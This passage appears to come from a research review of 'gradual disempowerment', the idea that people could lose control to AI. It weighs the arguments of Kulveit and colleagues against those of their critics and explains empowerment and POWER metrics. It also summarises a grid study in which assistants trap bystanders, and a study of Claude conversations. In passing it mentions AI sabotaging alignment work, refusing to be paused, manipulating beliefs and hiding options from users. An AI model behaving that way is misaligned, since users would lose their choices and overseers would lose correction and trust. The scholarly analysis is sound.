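Even with these numbers, the firms may both keep their reviewers if they compete every year and each expects the other to retaliate. Suppose that if North drops its reviewers, South permanently drops its own the following year. Compared with both firms keeping their reviewers, North then earns $3 million more in the first year and $1 million less in every later year. If North values a dollar of profit in any year at d times a dollar earned the year before, keeping its reviewers is at least as good for it when d/(1 − d) ≥ 3, or d ≥ 3/4. Restraint is harder to maintain when there are many firms, or when a newcomer can enter the market without reviewers.

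A government could also solve the insurers' problem with a law requiring human review, which both firms would have reason to support. Rival states have no government above them that can pass such a law. The example also leaves out the feedback between domains. One could add it by letting the firms spend their profits on lobbying against the law, or by letting the regulator replace its own staff with AI.

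Researchers could study real firms in the same way. If competition is the cause, firms whose customers can switch easily should drop human review sooner than firms whose customers can't, even when their AI is equally good. Kulveit and colleagues cite books on AI and business for the claim that oversight puts firms at a disadvantage, but they don't compare firms that kept people with firms that didn't. Klarna went back to hiring people, so removing them isn't always profitable.

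Such a study should also treat partly automated firms as a separate group, because *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone.

### Whether institutions must stop serving people they don't need

According to a podcast summary by Robert Wiblin, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud sees a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. He expects people to go from essential producers to "meddlesome parasites" in an economy of machines. The weakest step in this argument is the inference that institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them.

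Institutions already serve many people whose work they don't need. People who retired years ago still receive pensions and hospital care, and schools teach children who won't earn anything for a decade or more.

Defenders of the argument can reply that people whose work is needed speak for these groups. Children have parents who work and vote, and most children will work one day. Workers support pensions because they have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. If AI replaced nearly all workers, everyone would lose these advocates at once.

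This reply is plausible, but pensioners may instead do well because they vote, the law protects them and most people think they deserve support. Both explanations fit what we see today. To distinguish them, researchers could compare groups that are equally unproductive but have different advocates, such as children with working parents and children in state care. They could also check whether pensions shrink where workers lose bargaining power.

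Children receive care although they have almost no say in how the country is run. Adults in the same position would be well looked after but would still have lost control, which is relative disempowerment. Pensioners are a better counterexample because they influence governments long after they stop working.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Governments could also redistribute the gains from automation, especially to people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that redistribution makes people depend on the state, and that votes have an effect only if officials and soldiers carry out the result. Today, those officials and soldiers are citizens who can refuse to serve a government that ignores an election. If machines did their jobs, an election would bind the government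 only if whoever controlled the machines accepted the result.

Rentier states give this answer some support, but they don't show that a state stops serving its people whenever it needs them less. Norway was already a democracy when it grew rich from oil, and it has remained one. It still taxes its workers and employs human officials, so it doesn't show what would happen if the state needed nobody. It does suggest that the institutions a country has before the new money arrives matter.

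The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that people lose one of their protections when institutions stop needing them. They would have to rely more on laws, votes and the goodwill of whoever is in charge. Whether these are enough again depends on competition. MacInnes and colleagues, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, argue that rivalry forces states to adopt whatever is effective, whether or not it is good for people. But countries that compete fiercely today still spend heavily on pensions, so competition leaves them some freedom. Nobody has measured how much of that freedom would remain if a rival could run its economy and army without people.

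## The view that gradual loss of control is unproven or unlikely

Skeptics doubt that many small, sensible steps would leave people in general without control, but few of them think AI is harmless. Some worry more about AI systems that seek power, or about people who use AI to seize it. Others expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but under human direction.

### Whether the owners would lose control too

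The researcher Tom Davidson accepts that AI could make institutions need people less. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he objects that the paper doesn't explain how everyone would lose power. If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but somebody still owns the machines and receives the income.

Suppose an economy of 100 people produces 100 units of income a year. Everyone shares 60 units of wages equally, and the ten people who own all the capital split the other 40. Each owner receives 4.6 units and everyone else receives 0.6. AI then triples output and takes over all the work. The owners now receive 30 units each and the rest receive nothing. Power is extremely concentrated, but humanity has not lost it, because all the income still goes to people.

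AI systems might one day earn their own wages. Davidson thinks competition could push these wages down to the cost of running the systems, because anyone can make more copies while wages are above that cost. The systems would then have nothing to save, and governments could tax any surplus that remained. But companies face competition too, and some still earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and grow.

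His argument about culture is similar. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money decide what to buy. Those who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. Defenders of the gradual account reply that culture also shapes what people want to buy, and that a billionaire can pick up bad ideas from strangers online who have almost no money.

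Davidson finds it hardest to believe that the people at the top would lose power. The leaders of the main AI powers and AI companies number in the dozens. Truthful AI advisers could warn them, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes restraint easier, as it does for the two insurers. He guesses that a future in which AI systems are aligned but everyone is disempowered is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

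Duvenaud answers, in a passage quoted in Wiblin's summary, that kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. Shareholders could similarly own AI-run companies on paper while having little say in what those companies do. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because English kings lost much of their power to other people who wanted it. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. This history fits a struggle over power better than a drift that nobody intended.

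Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Davidson sets misaligned AI aside, and he counts a system as misaligned if it subtly neglects its user's interests. Many defenders call a system aligned if it does roughly what its developer wants, and they think people could still lose control to such systems. Davidson doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for long. He argues that millions of fast AI systems would be working on alignment for years, so they would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

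Davidson also tries to make the most convincing case for the opposing view. In his scenario, about twenty companies develop leading models and hundreds more adapt them for sale. People gain an advantage over each other by letting AI systems pursue aims of their own. They adopt beliefs that justify this and choose assistants that play down the long-term harm. A sensible minority keeps some control, but its share shrinks. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. Whether he or Kulveit and colleagues are right may depend largely on how many parties would have to agree to stop, since a few dozen leaders can negotiate more easily than hundreds of companies and billions of users.

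Davidson's view would be less plausible if the shareholders of a highly automated company tried to change its course and failed, even though its AI systems followed instructions. Kulveit and colleagues' view would be less plausible if people without property kept their political influence for decades in a country where AI did nearly all the work. On either view, the ninety people without capital have lost their income. Davidson's objection should not reassure them much, because it only changes which large-scale outcome they should fear.

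### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accounts of gradual loss leave out conflict. He takes two of them as typical, Kasirzadeh's and that of Kulveit and colleagues. He calls both technologically deterministic, meaning that technology drives events and society merely follows. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Both accounts assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. They include feedback that speeds up the loss but none that slows it down.
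2. Societies do not receive major technologies passively. People interpret them, organise for or against them and fight over them, and institutions in different countries handle them differently.
3. These responses have changed the course of earlier technologies, and similar responses to AI have already begun.
4. Therefore, the future of AI is more likely to branch, stall or reverse than to follow the smooth path these accounts describe.

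The charge that both accounts ignore resistance is only partly fair. In Kasirzadeh's story, society can recover from individual shocks but eventually collapses. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolts but expect automated police and soldiers to contain them. Jedlička knows this but thinks they treat the subject too briefly.

He has good historical evidence that people resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. His recent examples are hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the 2023 campaign by Hollywood screenwriters for rules on AI. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did.

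There is less evidence that resistance works. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios still needed writers, so the screenwriters' success also fits Kulveit and colleagues' account.

Jedlička's best answer is his idea of a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive. A social singularity is an upheaval that begins because people expect such a point, whether or not it ever comes. Expectations can have large effects even when they are false. For example, a rumour that a sound bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail. A warning about AI could have the opposite effect, by leading people to prevent what it predicts. If they act early enough, they will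 have the most bargaining power, because employers and governments will still need them.

But people have to notice a threat before they can act on it. A weaver who loses his wages knows it. Jedlička relies partly on reactance theory, which holds that people try to restore a freedom when they perceive a threat to it. The woman with the household assistant perceives no threat, because nobody has forbidden her anything and she never sees the policies the assistant left out. People in a comfortable society might not perceive one either.

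Some of the mechanisms on Jedlička's list could even speed up the loss of control. He describes a study in which children took only days to form strong bonds with robots that couldn't speak, and used them as a source of security while separated from their mothers. He suggests that people whose jobs depend on AI could join its makers in a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and that emotional bonds with AI could add to the bloc's support.

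If people respond in the ways Jedlička describes, a smooth decline is less likely than the two accounts suggest. But a path full of strikes and reversals can still end in loss of control. Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, that governments which suppress an upheaval may come out stronger, and that humanity has no guarantee of correcting its mistakes in time.

He has a stronger case against the claim that the loss would be global. The European Union has strict AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how AI is used, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Early decisions can also last a long time. In 1846, for instance, the British Parliament settled a dispute over how far apart rails should be, and the gauge it chose later spread across the United States. A country that required human review early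 might keep it for generations.

Defenders of the gradual loss of control argument would reply that rival states will outcompete those that are cautious about AI. Kulveit and colleagues have overestimated this pressure if countries with strict AI rules keep them for decades and still prosper. If AI replaces millions of workers in several countries and their protests don't change how employers use it, then Jedlička has overestimated resistance.

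### Whether people had control to begin with

The argument for gradual loss assumes that institutions serve people reasonably well today. Most plans to prevent the loss also assume that those who operate AI will behave reasonably, that the public can notice problems, and that institutions can then correct them. A sceptic can doubt all four assumptions on evidence unrelated to AI.

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared US government policy with what different groups of Americans wanted on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. When most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Public understanding may also be getting worse. Between 2017 and 2023, the share of American adults who scored at the lowest levels of an international literacy test rose from 19% to 28%. This evidence all comes from one country. Other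 researchers also dispute how to interpret the policy study, partly because average and rich Americans want the same thing on most questions.

On this view, the decline in people's ability to understand and govern their society came before their dependence on AI, and makes that dependence grow faster. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* gives the opposite order, in which people delegate first and then lose their abilities. Someone who doubts the starting point may be more pessimistic than Kulveit and colleagues, since the loss might already be well advanced.

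The doubt still matters because it affects what we can blame on AI. Suppose the retired woman had never opened her bills. She would not have lost any knowledge of her finances by handing them to the assistant, but a researcher who met her a year later might blame the assistant for her ignorance. Defenders can reply that people can lose influence even if they never had much. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people to some degree, not that they are just.

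To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how much influence people had before governments adopted AI. If that influence was already falling and kept falling at the same rate, AI would be a poor explanation for the decline. If it fell faster wherever officials relied most on AI, the sceptic would have to accept that AI was causing much of the decline.

### Whether people and institutions will adapt

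*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for adaptation. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they don't think this requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

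Their argument depends on how technologies spread. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes several stages. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models, and companies build products with it, such as code editors. Some individuals start using the products, perhaps to make simple apps, and only later do people and organisations adapt to what the technology makes possible. Every stage takes time, and a model's test scores don't show whether the products built on it are useful. Factories, to take a common example, gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took decades.

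This delay gives people time to find and fix problems. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between what an AI system can do and how much power people give it. They expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work, and companies to pay for it because poorly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. In the example of the two insurers, this would mean that the reviewers are worth more to a firm than the customers it could win by dropping them. Wherever that is true, competition gives firms a reason to keep human oversight.

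Radiology provides some support for this view. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Nine years later, Prospect reported that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when he said it. This is good evidence against predicting job losses from what a model can do. It's weaker evidence about systems that could do a radiologist's whole job, and the number of radiologists doesn't measure how often they overrule the models.

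Slow adoption is also a better argument against a sudden loss of control than against a gradual one. Electricity spread slowly, and modern societies still became unable to function without it. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related objection that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people depend on the power grid but also control it, through engineers and regulators who understand how it works. Gradual loss of control becomes a serious problem if those engineers and regulators come to rely on AI for that understanding.

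It is also unclear how much people would still control. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan himself expects AI to take over most of the decisions made by a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. This need not be a loss of control, since a chief executive who delegates most decisions can still set the company's goals and take decisions back. But he would need to know enough about the company to tell when to take a decision back.

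In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise forecasts that advanced AI will dissolve human institutions. This objection works against some predictions about AI, but not against that of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect companies and ministries to survive.

Davidson suggests leaving most of the work on gradual loss of control until the problem develops, because people will have time to adapt and can study it then with help from AI. This is sensible if people will still be able to act once they understand the problem. *Policy myopia* casts doubt on that by arguing that governments tend to deal with visible crises before hidden structural risks. A gradual loss of control might never produce a crisis visible enough to prompt action.

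It would be useful to know how often staff overrule AI systems, and whether they could still do the work without them. Counting the companies that use AI will not settle the dispute, because both sides expect the number to rise. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be hard to defend if banks and hospitals removed human reviewers, did well and never had to bring them back. Kulveit and colleagues' view would be hard to defend if AI became able to do nearly all of this work and institutions still kept giving people more authority over it, even in highly competitive industries.

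### Why a real personal case may show little about society

People with these doubts can accept that AI harms individuals. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published five months after their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI companions and "AI psychosis", a name for delusions linked to chatbot use, took most observers by surprise. They also note that many predicted harms, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, have not happened. In their view, a technology's social effects come from complex interactions between it and people, so they are hard to predict from the technology alone. For the same reason, one user's experience is a poor guide to those effects.

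A study of one woman and her assistant also leaves out any response that needs many people. If thousands of households had the same assistant, some might compare insurance premiums and discover that the shortlists were bad. They could complain to a newspaper, sue the manufacturer or demand a law that gave every customer the full list. The harm to her could be real and serious without giving any reason to expect the same outcome for a society. Studies of AI conversations also find that severe cases are rare, which makes it harder to generalise from one of them.

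The doubters also rely on analogies. They expect societies to adapt to AI as they did to power looms, railways and electricity. By Mary Hesse's standard, they need to show that whatever caused the earlier adaptation will also be present with AI. If people could adapt partly because factories and armies still needed them, those technologies are a poor guide to AI, which might remove that need.

Small cases can help test whether people notice what they are losing. Researchers could give two groups of users an assistant that gradually removes options, and tell only one group about each removal. If few people in either group asked for the options back, reactance would offer little protection even when people know what they have lost. If the informed group objected and the other didn't, a law requiring assistants to disclose what they leave out might help. The experiment would not show whether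 the people who objected would organise, so testing Jedlička's argument would require studying workplaces, unions or towns.

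## How a narrowing of options can be measured

Studying how people respond to losing options requires a measure of how much they have lost. Counting decisions would miss the loss in the case of the retired woman and her household assistant, so the measure has to capture what she could do. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have developed such measures for artificial agents, and the same formulas apply to people. The best known is empowerment, which measures in bits how much an agent's actions can affect its future states. A later measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could achieve each of many possible goals.

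### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no wine to open, because it is useful to be prepared. Preparedness can be measured without specifying a goal, by how many different results someone could bring about and how reliably.

Suppose a person is in state s and takes n actions in a row. Let A be the whole sequence of actions and S′ the state that results, as far as she can perceive it. Her empowerment is

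Eₙ(s) = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

H(S′) is the entropy of the result, which measures how uncertain an observer is about it before learning what she does. If each result s′ has probability p(s′), then H(S′) = −Σ p(s′) log₂ p(s′). H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows her actions. The difference, I(A; S′), is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing her actions reduces the uncertainty. It depends on how often she picks each sequence of actions, so empowerment is the largest value that any pattern of choices could give. A woman who renews the same policy every March therefore has as much empowerment as one who switches every year, as long as she could switch too.

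Suppose the woman can tell her assistant to pay a disputed bill or to withhold payment. She has one bit of empowerment over the bill if the assistant always obeys and none if it ignores her. If it obeys nine times out of ten and otherwise does the opposite, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain after she has spoken, so she has about 0.53 bits of empowerment. An unreliable assistant can therefore reduce her empowerment without removing any option, which fits Chin and colleagues' definition of control as reliably achieving goals. But an assistant that always did the opposite would leave her with a full bit, because she could get what she wanted by asking for the reverse.

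The formula becomes much simpler in a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state. Nothing is uncertain once the observer knows her actions, so H(S′|A) = 0 and the mutual information is just H(S′). Entropy is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely. She can make them so by picking one sequence for each state and using these sequences equally often. With N reachable states, each has probability 1/N, and

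Eₙ(s) = −N × (1/N) × log₂(1/N) = log₂ N

Empowerment in such a world is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach, the same kind of measure as Ashby's variety. Two sequences of actions that end in the same state count only once.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 and illustrated it with a maze of 100 squares. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions or stay put. Salge and colleagues report that empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 bits at the most confined position, where the agent can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits at the most open, where it can reach about 46.

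### A slow loss and a lost exit

The following two examples are invented, and in both of them each option leads reliably to a different outcome.

In the first, a user begins with 100 options, and each month a system removes 5% of those that remain. After 24 months she has about 29 options (100 × 0.95²⁴), a fall of 71%. Her empowerment over one step has fallen by only 27%, from 6.64 to 4.87 bits. She loses the same amount of empowerment every month, log₂(1/0.95) = 0.074 bits, although the system removes five options in the first month and fewer than two in the last.

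Someone who compared each month with the first would find by the fourteenth that she had lost one bit, or half her options. She would miss this loss if she compared each month only with the one before, because the monthly change would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary turnover of products and services. Studies of gradual loss therefore need a fixed baseline.

In the second example, a user has 64 options, one of which is to leave the service. Removing that option reduces her one-step empowerment from 6 bits to log₂ 63, or 5.98, a loss of about 0.02 bits. Removing any other option would reduce it by the same amount.

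But suppose that leaving opens up 1,000 further outcomes at the next step, while anyone who stays faces the same 63 again. Over two steps, she can reach 63 outcomes by staying, 1,000 by leaving at once, and one more by leaving at the second step. That makes 1,064 outcomes, or about 10.1 bits. Without the exit, she can reach 63, or about 6.0 bits. Removing the exit therefore takes away about 4.1 bits, roughly 180 times as much as before.

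Whether a lost exit shows up in the measurement therefore depends on the time horizon. The retired woman would need weeks to give up her assistant, so a calculation covering only the next day would leave out most of what she has lost. Salge and colleagues describe the same problem in the maze, where an agent in a locked room can have the same empowerment over a single step as one in an open field.

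A horizon can also be too long. With 100 steps, an agent can get from any square of the maze to any other, so every square has the same empowerment, whether it is a dead end or a crossroads. Researchers who study assistants could report several horizons, including one at least as long as it takes a user to stop using the assistant.

### Averaging over possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They developed POWER to study whether AI systems would tend to seek power. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The optimal value V\*(s) is the most reward an agent could collect from state s onwards if it always chose as well as possible. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ for each step, where γ is between 0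 and 1. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)] over many goals R

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose we draw the reward of each state at random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With k states to choose from, its POWER is k/(k + 1).

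For the user who went from 100 options to 29, the value given by this formula falls only from 0.990 to 0.967, so the best of 29 random options is nearly as good as the best of 100. Losing most options may therefore do little harm if many of them are good and the system removes them at random. It does more harm if the system removes the best ones first, as it might if the manufacturer earned a commission on the others.

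The two measures treat trivial options differently. Suppose three home-insurance policies offer identical cover and differ only in the logo on the letter. Choosing between them gives 1.58 bits of empowerment because they are three distinct outcomes. If the goals being averaged concern only the cover, all three policies earn the same reward under each goal, and the woman has a POWER of 1/2, as she would with a single policy. If the policies offered different kinds of cover, each valued independently, her POWER would be 3/4.

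POWER handles trivial options better, but only because whoever chose the goals had decided that logos don't matter. If we drew a separate reward for each policy, the three logos would count as much as three kinds of cover. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the choice of goals. If the goals reward only a dead end, it has the highest possible POWER. An analyst could make a similar judgment to improve the empowerment measure, by treating policies with the same cover as one outcome.

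POWER also counts choices made along the way. Suppose the woman chooses a doctor this year and a hospital next year. In one town her choice of doctor determines the hospital, while in another she can combine either of two doctors with either of two hospitals. She can reach the same two hospitals in both towns, so her two-step empowerment over where she ends up is the same. But only in the second town can she always have both the doctor and the hospital she prefers, and POWER is generally higher there. Turner and colleagues give an abstract version of this case, and another in which empowerment rises and falls depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

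Another objection to empowerment is that its horizon is arbitrary. POWER avoids a sudden cut-off by using a discount factor, γ. But an analyst who applies POWER to a person still has to choose the value of γ, and a low value hides the loss of a later option much as a short horizon does.

A newer proposal also measures power in bits, but bases it on the goals a person can attain. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that empowerment lacks a clear connection to attaining goals. For each possible goal, they estimate the chance C that a person would attain it, given how people actually behave, with a discount for delay. They define her power as log₂ Σ Cᶻ, summed over the goals, with z greater than 1, and suggest z = 2. If she can attain any one of k goals for certain, her power is log₂ k.

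The exponent gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably obtain. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she can only choose which of two coins to toss, and the four possible results are all different, she has a one-in-two chance of any given result, so by this measure she has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Her empowerment is one bit in both cases, because she always determines which coin is tossed. The newer measure seems closer to control as Chin and colleagues define it, since she can't reliably obtain any of the four results. It still counts every goal on its list equally, so a list full of trivial goals would inflate it too.

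### A user, a bystander and an assistant

When several people share an environment, one person's empowerment can depend on what another does. Salge and colleagues describe simulations by Philippe Capdepuy and others in which each agent tried to maximise its own empowerment. In some settings all the agents did well, and in others one could gain only if another lost.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an AI assistant helps one of two people. The simulated world is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each head for a goal square by the shortest route. Whoever reaches a goal earns a point and gets a new goal elsewhere. The assistant can move the boxes, which can block either person's way.

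The assistant learns by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and gradually favouring those that earn a higher score. Yang and colleagues compared two scores. Under empowerment maximisation, the assistant scores well when the user has high empowerment over the next three steps, and it has no information about anyone's goals. Under goal inference, it tries to work out the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither score includes anything about the bystander.

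To measure the effect on the bystander, Yang and colleagues compared two assistants in the same layout. They added up the bystander's empowerment over an episode of 50 steps, first with the trained assistant and then with one that acts at random. If J is this total, with later steps counting slightly less, then

disempowerment = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

A positive number means that the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence than the random one did. The comparison is counterfactual, meaning that it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. This is better than comparing someone's options now with those she had two years ago, because changes unrelated to the assistant affect both totals in the counterfactual comparison.

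Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four versions of the assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

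The score made little difference for the two weaker assistants but a large one for the two stronger ones, though more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Both scores used the same layouts, so the grid alone can't explain the losses. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze her to remove it. The other assistant computed the user's future options assuming the bystander would wander about, so it had less reason to stop her.

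They also watched the layouts with the greatest losses. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and sat on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it. A third left the bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The fourth kept freezing the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user.

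These results show that an assistant can narrow a third person's options while trying only to help its user. The household assistant could do the same if it always booked the earliest appointment at the clinic, because someone else would have to wait longer.

The percentages are harder to interpret. The definition counts any drop in empowerment as disempowerment, however small. A rate of 43% means that in the other 57% of layouts the bystander had at least as much empowerment as with the random assistant. The program that generates the layouts also starts the user where boxes can trap it, so that an assistant has something to do. The rates describe these grids and are weak evidence of how often real assistants harm bystanders.

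The measured loss also depends on the baseline. Yang and colleagues describe the random assistant as "no assistance", but an assistant that moves boxes at random would presumably sometimes free the bystander in the corner by accident, which would explain why leaving her there counts as a loss. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, leaving her there would not count as disempowering her. A study of real assistants would also have to choose a baseline, since people who don't use an assistant might rely on a relative, a broker or nobody.

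The estimate is also simpler than the full definition of empowerment because it uses the mutual information for randomly chosen actions instead of the maximum. The algorithm tries each possible first move, has everyone move at random for the rest of the three steps, and records where the bystander ends up. This measures how restricted her movement is, but not how the trained assistant would respond to her next move, which a person who shares a home or an office with an assistant would want to know.

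As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 further layouts, in 106 of which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest. As a result, the bystander reached more goals but the user reached fewer. The assistant must also know what each bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

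Some researchers would go beyond measuring human power and make it the main objective of AI systems. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) analyses simple situations, runs an experiment in a grid, and suggests that this may be safer than maximising external rewards. But the possible side effects it lists include manipulating people's beliefs, sometimes refusing to be paused, and shifting power from one person to another. A measure that is useful for finding losses of power can still be risky as a target for a powerful system.

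### Options that people can't find or don't value

An option can be useless to the person who has it. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a lottery. Some choice of ticket would win, and a perfect chooser would pick it, but it seems wrong to say that an ordinary player has the power to win. Turner therefore defines a version of POWER that uses the best plan a person knows instead of the best possible plan.

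This version describes the woman's shortlists well. She could still buy any of the forty policies by telephone, so if we again give each policy a random value between 0 and 1, her POWER is 40/41 (about 0.98). If she knows of only three, it is 3/4 (0.75). When the gap between the two numbers is large, telling her about the other policies would restore much of what she has lost. Telling her would not help if both numbers are low, because the options themselves have gone.

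Empowerment treats hidden options similarly, because it counts only the results a person can tell apart. Salge and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent can push a box but can't perceive it. The agent's empowerment is the same as if the box weren't there. Researchers applying either measure to a real person would have to find out what she knows, but asking her about a policy would reveal that it exists.

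People also value their options unequally. The woman may care more about her niece's calls than about access to every plumber in the county, but a simple count gives equal weight to losing those calls and losing one plumber. Researchers could weight the goals in POWER by what she says matters to her, but after years with the assistant, her answers may partly reflect what it has shown her. Neither measure is designed to detect situational disempowerment, such as holding false beliefs or acting against one's own values, which can happen while every option remains open.

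### From a grid to a society

All of these measures require a model of the world that gives the probability of each result for each sequence of actions. In a grid, the rules of the simulation provide that model. Nobody has one for a person's life, and even with one, the calculation would soon become unmanageable. An agent with five possible actions has 3,125 sequences over five steps and about 60 quadrillion over 24. Approximations exist, but they can be no better than the model they use. If the assistant itself supplied the model, the woman would be relying on it to report how much control she had lost to it.

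Most calculations of empowerment also assume that a person chooses all her actions in advance. Capdepuy showed in one example that being able to react along the way increases empowerment. Chin and colleagues consider this loop of sensing, deciding and intervening essential to control, so the standard calculation leaves out part of what people lose when they stop checking.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by studying one part of life at a time. For home insurance, they could list the policies on the market, check which ones a person can buy, and time how long it takes her to switch without the assistant. They could then compare her results with those of similar people who don't have an assistant. This would measure a narrowing of options in a real household, though it would not give a single number for someone's control over her life.

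Measuring power across a society also requires a way to combine individual scores. With simple addition, one person with 11 bits and another with 1 have a total of 12, the same as two people with 6 each. Heitzig and Potham reject simple addition because they are mainly worried about disempowerment. In one version of their formula, two people with powers I₁ and I₂ have a combined score of −log₂(2^−I₁ + 2^−I₂). The equal pair scores 5 and the unequal pair scores about 1. A rise in total power that went only to the owners of AI companies would therefore hardly affect the score. This choice is reasonable if the aim is to avoid concentrating power, but it is a value judgment that no experiment could confirm.

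The grids also lack most of what the main accounts of large-scale loss depend on. They contain no rival firms like the two insurers, each of which drops its reviewers because the other might. The bystander follows a fixed routine and can't complain, organise or learn to avoid the assistant, so the simulations can't test Jedlička's claim that people would resist. Yang and colleagues recognise that bystanders who adapt might change the results, and leave testing this to future work.

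A measure of individual options can also miss control that people have only as a group. A single ballot almost never changes who wins an election, so each voter's empowerment over the result is close to zero whether or not officials count the votes honestly. Measures based on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a collective choice if they agree, could distinguish an honest count from a dishonest one.

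## Whether people who use AI lose control over their own decisions

Some researchers have rated real users' conversations with AI for signs that the users are adopting false beliefs or handing over personal decisions. Others have given people AI help, taken it away and tested what they could still do. Both kinds of study give some cause for concern. But researchers have mostly not measured users' options, so neither kind shows whether a person's options shrink month after month, as the retired woman's did.

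### A week of conversations with Claude

Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud published the first large study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?*, in January 2026. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, and all the study's conversations came from Claude's consumer service. Anthropic had a commercial interest in finding few problems, while Douglas and Duvenaud, two of Kulveit's co-authors, had already argued that the danger was serious. Outsiders can't check the results against the private conversations, but they can apply the published rating instructions to other assistants.

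The study concerns situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the site is scrubland when endangered species live there. It might press her into putting jobs first although she cares more about the forest. Or she might understand the facts and her own values but, because she is short of time, send a public comment the assistant drafted that misstates her view.

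A conversation rarely reveals the user's values, so the study mainly rates disempowerment potential, the risk that one of these things will follow. A doctor has the potential to disempower a patient because the doctor controls the prescriptions and knows more about the illness, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does.

There are three kinds of potential, each with four levels from none to severe:

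- Reality distortion potential is severe when, for example, the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
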